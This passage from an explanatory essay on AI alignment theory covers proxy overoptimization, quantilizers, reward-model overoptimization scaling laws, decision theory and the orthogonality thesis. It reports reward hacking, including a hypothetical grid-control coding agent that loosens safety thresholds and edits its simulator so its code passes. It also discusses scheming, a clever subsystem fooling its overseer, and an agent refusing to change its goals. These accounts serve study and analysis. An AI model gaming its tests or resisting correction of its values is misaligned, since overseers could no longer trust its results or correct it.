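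Which optimizers are at risk depends on where the error falls. If the option that scores 50 were the one worth −1,000, the maximiser, the quantilizer and the satisficer would never pick it, but best-of-nine and the random picker might. Errors tend to gather at the top, though, because overestimating an option moves it up the ranking. If every score is a true value plus some random noise, the highest scores will mostly belong to options that are good and whose noise also happened to raise their scores.

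Anyone who knows the true values can split an agent's shortfall into a failure of search and a failure of the objective. The search failure is the gap between the maximum score of 100 and the agent's mean score, and the objective failure is the gap between its mean score and the mean true value. The random picker has a search failure of 49.5 and an objective failure of 11, compared with 0 and 1,100 for the maximiser.

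Without the true values, one can still strengthen the search and see whether the results get better or worse. Looking further would have helped the hill climber stuck on square 2, but better training wouldn't have helped OpenAI's language model with the flipped reward, which was already very good at producing the wrong thing. This test doesn't distinguish a bad utility function from a bad world model. An agent that wrongly believes a plan will go well overrates it just as an agent with a faulty utility function does, and a more thorough search makes either agent more likely to find a plan it overrates.

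Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalise the example in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare an agent that knows nothing with one that knows its environment and maximises a proxy for the reward its designer cares about. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with catastrophic results. They also imagine a capable coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes.

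A designer can patch any one of these loopholes after noticing it. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information the proxy would have to carry about the true reward to be safe without such patches. Their lower bound is roughly proportional to

(1 / p) × (bits it takes to single out one safe outcome)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. If p is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

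The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Real preferences are far more regular. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into known clusters that share a value, and argue that the bound can stay large, but they still treat different clusters as unrelated. The bound is therefore most worrying for outcomes so strange that people's reactions to familiar ones are a poor guide to their value.

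They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". If an agent stays close enough to harmless default behaviour, even a proxy that carries very little information can improve on that default. The satisficer's 53.2 against the random picker's 39.5 is a small example. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

### Quantilizers and a bound on cost

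Quantilizers are an attempt at a principled way to choose how strongly an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution γ over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of γ's probability, and samples from those in proportion to γ. With q = 1, it samples from γ itself. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser over the actions to which γ gives nonzero probability.

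Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. Taylor's bound is

E[c] under the q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × E[c] under γ

The bound holds because keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it back up to 1 multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. In the example, γ is the random picker, which loses 11 points on average to the bad option. The top-tenth quantilizer loses 110, ten times as much, which is the most the bound allows.

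The limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the hidden harm is or which actions cause it. Quantilization also has the highest expected utility of all the rules that guarantee the same limit. Best-of-nine, for example, never makes an option more than nine times as likely as the random picker does, so its limit is nine. A quantilizer with q = 1/9 has the same limit, but its average score is 94.9, four points higher than best-of-nine's.

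The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Costs are never negative and depend only on the action.** If an action is harmless when a person takes it but harmful when a machine does, the cost under γ is no guide.
- **The base distribution is fairly safe.** Ten times a negligible cost may be acceptable, but ten times a serious one probably isn't.
- **The agent makes one choice.** If it quantilizes three successive choices separately with q = 1/10, some sequences of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under γ. Treating the whole sequence as one action brings the limit back to ten.

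A less obvious problem arises if ordinary human actions often have very good or very bad consequences that roughly cancel out. The base distribution then looks harmless on average, even though the expected harm from the bad consequences alone is high. A quantilizer could multiply that harm without keeping the benefits that offset it.

Quantilizers also trade off safety against usefulness. If a person would find a good enough plan only once in a million tries, q must be about one in a million for the quantilizer to find such plans reliably, and the bound then allows up to a million times the expected harm of the person's own plans.

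Satisficers have a different weakness. An agent that accepts any score of at least 60 also accepts 100, and MIRI points out that building a maximiser can be a very effective way to satisfice. The satisficer in the table did well because it picked at random among 41 acceptable options, but satisficers don't have to pick at random. A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem, as long as building a maximiser is rare under γ.

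### One learned reward, two ways to optimise it

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when different optimizers maximise the same flawed objective. Developers often train language models against a learned reward model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Measuring a reward model's errors takes many human judgements, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its choices between pairs of responses to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a proxy as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every stage.

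They used two optimizers. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that it comes to produce responses with higher proxy scores. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold scores then fit these curves, with different values of α and β for each method:

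| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which all the gains are gone | 2 × the peak distance | about 2.7 × the peak distance |

The last two rows follow from the formulas in the first. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

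Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy to get the same effect, good or bad. That doesn't make it the gentler optimizer, because a policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores rather than against distance from the original policy, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

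Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0. Then a response with proxy score x̂ has an expected gold score of

x̂ × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is also a gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall they observed to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

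A more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same size. So "a stronger optimizer" here has to mean one that optimizes the proxy harder, which a larger model does not necessarily do.

Later work extended the comparison to direct alignment algorithms, a third kind of optimizer, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so these results don't show which of the two curves the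 algorithms follow.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy comes from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the expected gain is at most

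σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant, and the best of m normal draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). Once K reaches roughly log(pM), further optimisation has no more information to use. More data helps only slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons raises this ceiling by a factor of about 1.4.

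They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M), a fit that explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root.

The same relationship held for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its proxy score (also called Boltzmann choice). Tilting is an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples instead of training a policy, so the finding is compatible with the different curves that Gao and colleagues found. The data may limit how much any optimizer can gain, while the method affects how it reaches those gains and how fast it then loses them.

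Other researchers have tried to prevent the fall by changing the optimizer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from the problem when n is large, and studies a softer version that can be set anywhere between sampling from the original model and taking the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a term based on pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle that counts uncertain estimates for less. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. One could treat that term as part of the decision rule or as a correction to the scores, so the line between optimizer and utility function here is partly a matter of convention.

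### Two ways to win at chess

Chess programs all have the same objective, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Differences between strong programs therefore come from the optimizer. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source engine Stockfish searched in very different ways.

Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through moves and replies, assumes each side will choose its best move, and skips lines of play that provably can't affect the result. It scored the positions it reached by adding up features designed by experts, such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

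AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with the rules of the game and random moves. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search hasn't tried often, and averages the network's estimates for the positions it reaches.

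*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match in which AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. In a 1,000-game match described in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six while examining about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for Stockfish.

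We can't tell from these matches which part of the optimizer made the difference, because the programs differed in both how they scored positions and how they searched. AlphaZero also ran on four specialised AI chips that would not have helped Stockfish. A later change to Stockfish is more informative. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network to score positions but kept alpha-beta search (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*). The first official release with the network, in September, was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor on Elo, the standard chess rating scale (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026).

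The two approaches have kept merging since then. The developers of Stockfish 14 trained their network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network. Stockfish still searches very fast, and Stockfish 18 could already examine more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware.

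*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, a gap that means Stockfish should score about 77 per cent against Leela. Alpha-beta search evidently didn't hold Stockfish back in 2017, and AlphaZero's learned evaluation probably explains much of its advantage. The same paper describes a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search, choosing moves directly from the board position.

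The number a chess engine gives to a position is an estimate of how the game will end, not the engine's utility function. When Stockfish's developers replaced their hand-designed evaluation with a neural network, the engine judged positions better but still played for the same result. The evaluation is therefore part of the optimizer, as is the search. Much of Stockfish's skill is also specific to chess, which fits the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no search method is better than the rest when averaged over all possible objectives.

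### When perfect search still leaves a disagreement

With unlimited time, both chess engines could search the game to its end and would agree on which moves win. Other optimizers disagree even after they have finished computing. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) summarizes. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this, but not what the prediction was.

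Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcomes to expect given that the agent takes it. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works out these values:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent takes one box. The predictor hardly needs to be good for this, since any accuracy above 50.05 per cent is enough.

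Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. The money is already in place, so the agent's choice can't change it. If the probability that the closed box is full is m, taking only the closed box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This is true for every value of m, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

The two agents value only money, and they can agree on everything about the boxes and the predictor's record. Neither has overlooked an option or miscalculated. They differ in the rule that turns values and beliefs into a choice, so that rule must belong to the optimizer. The usual formula for expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability given the act, is the evidential rule if read literally. Both rules lead to the same choice in ordinary cases such as the walker's umbrella, because taking an umbrella neither causes rain nor provides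 evidence of it.

Philosophers still disagree about which rule is rational. One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, which looks like a strong argument for one-boxing if money is all they want. Defenders of two-boxing reply that the problem rewards irrational people. They argue that one could also invent a problem that pays agents for following "alphabetical decision theory", and nobody would take that as a reason to follow it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a third rule that also takes one box, rejects the comparison. The predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, not to how it decides, so an agent with any decision rule could get the million by taking one box.

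Some philosophers also doubt that a rational agent could have the beliefs the problem requires. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds to a challenge to describe such a case in full. It analyses how a predictor could become accurate enough and what a participant should then believe about the predictor.

The timing of the choice also matters to a causal agent. Before the prediction, the agent's disposition can still affect what the predictor puts in the box. If someone offered at that point to turn the agent into a reliable one-boxer, it would expect to gain $979,000 by accepting, so its desire for money would give it a reason to abandon its decision rule.

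## Why almost any pairing can exist

In the cases so far, it mostly worked to change one part of an agent and keep the other, but those were small puzzles, idealised equations and programs with narrow tasks. In the same paper as the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims much more broadly that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph.

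"Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It measures how good an agent's optimizer is and does not include good judgement about what to want. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain normally, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent.

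Bostrom qualifies the thesis in several ways. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. An agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to its decision-making, and that connection takes processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is logically possible, so giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

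Even if almost any pairing can exist, it doesn't follow that every optimizer accepts every utility function. Stockfish plays superb chess, but getting it to make paperclips would require building most of a new program. The online post *orthogonality is expensive* quotes a passage that describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an AI's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". A commenter replied that the familiar thesis is instead that, for any goal, there is a possible AI that would try to carry it out. That could be true even if no such AI had goals that could be separated from its intelligence.

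### What the strong form adds

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky splits the thesis into a weak and a strong form. Both concern tractable goals, which are goals an agent could feasibly work out how to achieve. According to the weak form, an intelligent agent that pursues any such goal is possible. Under the strong form, this agent also doesn't have to be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and it only needs to do the thinking required to find policies that lead to high-scoring outcomes.

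Suppose aliens pay a superintelligence for paperclips, and it can make a trillion a year. Suppose the best possible agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can make only a billion, because it has to stop itself from noticing how pointless they are. Making a billion a year may still take a lot of intelligence, so the weak form could be true. The strong form would be false, because wanting paperclips for their own sake would make an agent worse at producing them than working for pay would.

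Arbital's version of the strong form defines a goal's difficulty as only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve it in the outside world. Any extra trouble with keeping the goal is therefore evidence against the thesis. If agents that want paperclips had special trouble continuing to want them, counting that trouble as part of the goal's difficulty would make the strong form true by definition but empty.

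Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, suggests a way to make the strong form more precise in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, using the length of an agent's code:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant

If the code for intelligence takes a million bits and the goal takes a thousand, the agent should take about 1,001,000 bits plus some fixed amount to connect them. A goal that needed its own custom way of thinking would break this rule. Taylor believes the strong form is false, partly because some goals fit some kinds of mind more naturally than others.

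*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also uses the labels "weak" and "strong", but for a different distinction. Its weak thesis is that more or less any pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in some environment, and its strong thesis is that this holds in every environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against the strong thesis. Two people who both reject "strong orthogonality" may therefore be rejecting different claims.

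### Agents with a free slot

The most direct way to show that an agent can exist is to write down its equations. Ring and Orseau wrote equations with a slot for the utility function and filled it in four ways. AIXI, as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter originally defined it, maximises only a reward that arrives with its observations. Its prior gives each computable environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so each extra bit halves the weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. Other agents can still earn more reward than AIXI in particular environments.

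Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a utility function u over whole histories of actions and observations:

best policy = argmax_π E[ u(history) | π ]

The expectation uses AIXI's prior. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy exists whenever u is continuous, meaning that the utilities of a history's possible continuations get closer together as one specifies more of the history.

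Without continuity, there may be no best policy. One of their examples can be pictured as a button that earns the agent 1 − 1/t if it first presses it at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. The failure is mild, because an agent that presses at step 1,000 comes within 0.001 of the limit of 1.

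A utility function for AIXI also has to cover histories that break off, or the agent needs some other rule for dealing with them, because some environments in its prior stop producing observations. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is then worth 1. If the end means death and no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. But if the agent treats the end as a gap in its model, and pessimistically assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 from then on, the risky policy is worth 4/3, more than the safe policy.

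These formulas support the weak form for agents with unlimited computing power. They refute the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds must come to value the same things, since the same argmax works for any continuous u. But u is a function of what the agent does and observes, while a goal such as making paperclips concerns the world. Forged observations might satisfy such an agent, as they satisfied Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker. Arbital makes a similar point about AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, but doesn't treat it as a counterexample. The thesis requires only that some suitable design exist for each goal, and it doesn't have to be this one.

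*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because its actions are only limit-computable. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's next action, but in general nobody can tell when it has settled.

The larger gap is in the argument for the strong form, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and so can't show whether some goals take more computation to pursue than others. *The Obliqueness Thesis* objects that maximising expected utility is intractable in complex environments, so an argument from idealised agents like AIXI assumes extreme intelligence from the start and ignores agents that have to approximate.

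Yudkowsky answers that researchers have been working towards designs that need less computation, all of which still allow a free choice of utility function. As of early 2017, the most recent ones needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone who rejects the thesis would have to hold that only certain goals will remain possible once designs become practical. It would be strange if the only one left were kindness to all thinking creatures. But the lack of any known obstacle is weak evidence while most of the work towards practical designs remains to be done.

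Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raises this problem in the comments on Arbital, where some readers had put their confidence in the thesis at 99 per cent. He thinks the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents exist, and notes that this argument doesn't address efficiency. Yudkowsky asks whether a paperclip maximiser that was 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent would be enough. Christiano had in mind efficiency that approaches 100 per cent as systems become more sophisticated, but he considers 99 per cent confidence too high even if the thesis required only 50 per cent efficiency.

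A small loss of efficiency might not matter much in practice. Christiano imagines two projects competing to take over the world, with productivities that vary randomly by a factor of about two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still has about a 48 per cent chance of being more productive. So even if the strong form is slightly false, agents with the favoured goals might not have much of an advantage, although a handicap matters more if the competition is long or has many entrants.

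### Making paperclips for pay

The payment argument supports the strong form more directly. Suppose aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for policies that produce more. An agent that simply wants paperclips can do the same, because which policies produce more paperclips is a factual question.

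If aliens pay $1,000,000 for each paperclip, someone who cares only about that money has a utility of 1,000,000 × (number of paperclips), and someone who cares only about paperclips has a utility of 1 × (number of paperclips). These functions differ only in scale, so the two agents should choose the same policies as long as the offer stands.

*Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed their family wouldn't quit out of boredom unless other work paid equally well. The page argues that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind with the same calculations "hooked right into the action system". This second mind could still make cubes even if it knew exactly what people find funny or meaningful.

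The second mind's lack of curiosity need not make it worse at science. If aliens paid people to make paperclips, those who wanted the money would study metallurgy, eat properly and cooperate with each other, because all of this leads to more paperclips. An agent that understands these benefits as well as we do has the same reason to do the same things. If more curiosity would produce more paperclips, then being more curious is a better policy for making paperclips, and a sufficiently capable agent could find that policy too.

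A commenter on Arbital objects that this argument seems to compare how hard different goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold. The paid worker has other desires, and the argument assumes that removing them would not damage the skills they helped to build. That is plausible for calculations someone has already written down, but less certain for the ability to invent new ones, which in humans developed alongside curiosity, pride and boredom. The argument makes the strong form the natural default, but getting from an agent that works for pay to one that wants the product still requires a design.

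### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to extend the argument from ideal agents to machines that people could build. He concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and restricts it to goals that are simple enough to be feasible and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Since one can always make an agent less capable, he only needs to defend the claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any of these goals.

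#### Physically possible agents

Armstrong begins with AIXI, on the premise that any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal. An agent like AIXI can't exist in our universe, so Armstrong imagines asking one to design the best possible real-world agent with some goal G. If it succeeds, an intelligent agent with goal G can exist.

The argument's weak point is that the super-agent can find an efficient real-world agent with goal G only if such an agent is possible, which is what the argument is supposed to establish. Armstrong gives better support by listing what anyone who denies the thesis must accept. They must accept that, for some goal G, a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal, and couldn't achieve G by its own efforts either, however much it wanted to. This applies the payment argument to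 a society instead of a worker. Armstrong thinks such a failure runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

#### Human-level machines

The next step assumes that people can build human-level AI. If they build it with a separate utility function, they can replace that function. Armstrong doesn't rely on this, because neural networks, evolved programs and humans may have no such part. But people can probably still give the AI any goal that some human has had, including the goals of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Designers could then push these goals to extremes, or build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart somebody else's plans.

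Armstrong's most general method uses a threat. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything without becoming any less intelligent. Paying someone to do a job works in a similar way. A designer could build the threat into a single program with two parts. The first part's goal is to survive. The second, which doesn't have to be clever, measures progress towards G and punishes the first for failing.

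The threat works only for goals that the simple part can measure, and the clever part has a reason to fool it. Whether the program's final goal is really G also depends on what counts as having a goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the program could pass. But in Bostrom's sense, the clever part's only final goal is still to survive. The threat is better evidence for the weak form than for the strong form, because the program has to spend some of its resources policing itself.

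#### Superintelligent machines

Armstrong thinks the thesis is weakest at the last step, because the process that creates a superintelligence might be unable to give it certain goals. The thesis could fail in two ways. One is "incompleteness", where no superintelligence we could build would have goals from certain large categories. The other is "convergence", where every superintelligence we could build would end up with one of a small set of goals.

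If convergence were true, designers with almost any other goal would fail to pass it on to their agent, even if they foresaw the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, and quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The argument is weaker against incompleteness, as Armstrong admits, because it is easier to believe that agents can't have some kinds of goal than that they can't have nearly all of them.

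Armstrong also argues from oracles, which are superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best achieves G, so the two together would make a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to say that oracles are impossible. This argument assumes that the oracle has no goal of its own that affects its answers, and that the human-level AI can think of the right actions to ask about, since the oracle would predict the results of only those actions.

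Armstrong claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, not to have proved it. The argument does achieve the modest aim of an earlier draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, which was to make people argue for the view that a sufficiently smart AI will work out the right morality, rather than assume it.

### Brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

The weakest argument for the thesis appeals to the number of possible minds. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are up to 2^1,000,000 of them, and a claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. Bostrom adds that human minds occupy only a small corner of this space. Even people who seem as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains.

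These observations help correct the habit of asking what "AI" will want, as if it were a single new species. But nothing in the argument is specific to goals, so it applies equally well to any property, including impossible ones. A commenter on Arbital compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers, when in fact none does.

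Opponents can press this point with a parody. There are very many possible minds, so some brilliant ones must believe that 2 + 2 = 5. If we reject this conclusion, why should we accept brilliant minds that want only paperclips? Yudkowsky answers by checking each argument for the thesis separately:

- **The number of minds.** The parody succeeds. There may be minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but they could all be weak, defective or hard to specify, and the same might be true of minds that want paperclips.
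- **The causes of judgements.** Something in our minds makes us prefer curing cancer to making paperclips, and a mind with different causes would have a different preference. This is equally true of our belief that 2 + 2 = 4, so the parody succeeds here too. A better version starts from Hume's distinction between facts and values. The material world contains quarks but no "better than" relation among them, so one can change what an agent prefers without changing what it predicts. There is no clear equivalent for arithmetic.
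- **Instrumental reasons.** An agent that wants paperclips can have the same reasons as we do to learn science. An agent that gets sums wrong has no comparable way to avoid its handicap.
- **Stability.** Someone who believes that the sky is green will change their mind if they trust their eyes, but no observation gives a paperclip maximiser a similar reason to stop wanting paperclips.
- **Payment and construction.** AIXI has a slot for the utility function. Nobody has a design that works well and lets its user choose what 2 + 2 equals.

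The reply succeeds because arithmetic is part of the optimizer. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will expect two pairs of batteries to power a device that needs five, and it will make mistakes like this whatever it wants. An agent with a strange utility function can predict everything correctly and still prefer a different result. But the parody does show that the argument from numbers fails, so the case for the thesis has to rest on the other arguments.

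### From "can exist" to "is equally likely"

A keyboard can produce 11,881,376 different strings of five letters, but some are much more likely to be typed than others because people mostly type words. Similarly, an agent could exist for almost every combination of intelligence and goals even if nearly all the agents that people ever build have similar goals.

*If Anyone Builds It*, which defends the orthogonality thesis, states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with a given goal, and that any training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others. Bostrom, another proponent, suggests that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. If he is right, how easy an AI is to build depends on its final goal.

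Other wordings make it easy to confuse the two claims. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", and the picture of two axes suggests agents scattered evenly across a graph. Armstrong concludes that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". This could mean that few combinations are impossible, which is what the argument supports, or that knowing an agent's intelligence gives us almost no information about which goals to expect. Tarsney describes the thesis as roughly that there is "no intrinsic relationship" between intelligence and final goals, but then explains this as the much weaker claim that an intelligent system is not guaranteed to have any particular goal.

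Each claim needs its own kind of support:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent agent with goal G can exist | One possible design, however impractical |
| Intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals | One possible intelligent agent with bad goals |
| Goal G adds no cost of its own | A comparison of efficient agents with different goals |
| People could build an agent with goal G | A workable method for giving an agent that goal |
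| The agents people build will probably have bad goals | Evidence about how designers and training shape goals |
| All goals are equally likely | A process that creates agents and favours no goal over another |

Counting possible goals can't fill the gap between the top and bottom of this table. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope consider an argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI because more schemers than non-schemers would score well in training. They argue that parallel reasoning would imply that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Networks often do well on new data, so this reasoning is unreliable. They argue that it misapplies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome. Tarsney's randomly drawn utility functions avoid this mistake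 as long as they represent ignorance about an agent's goals rather than a forecast of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini discuss a related point by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the orthogonality thesis could be true but irrelevant. Safety depends on the goals that future systems will actually have, and human intentions, technical limits and training will probably constrain these. They add that any strong reasons to expect essentially arbitrary goals "deserve to be stated more clearly than they have been".

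*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that an intelligent agent could in theory pursue any goal, but calls scenarios based on a complete separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to expect evolved minds to have certain kinds of values. It makes an evolved paperclip maximiser unlikely, but doesn't show that one is impossible. How far the argument applies to machines depends on whether the process that makes them intelligent ties learning to needs in the same way.

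## Whether a capable agent would revise its own values

Even if a highly intelligent agent that wants only paperclips can exist, it might not keep that goal. If it can rewrite its own code, it can rewrite its utility function, and an agent intelligent enough to master physics could presumably ask whether paperclips are worth wanting.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what it does, he doesn't want anyone murdered, and he expects that he would commit murders after taking it, so he refuses. Arbital uses this example to argue that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind, because a kind successor would make fewer paperclips. The general argument has five steps:

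1. An agent with utility function U picks the option with the highest expected U.
2. Replacing U with another function V is one of its options.
3. If it does this, it will from then on pick the options with the highest expected V.
4. Those choices will usually achieve less U than the choices it would otherwise have made.
5. So it usually keeps U.

In symbols, the agent switches only if

E[ U | switch to V ] > E[ U | keep U ]

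V matters here only because it affects what the agent does later. A pill that would make Gandhi a contented murderer would appeal to him no more than a pill that would make him an unhappy murderer.

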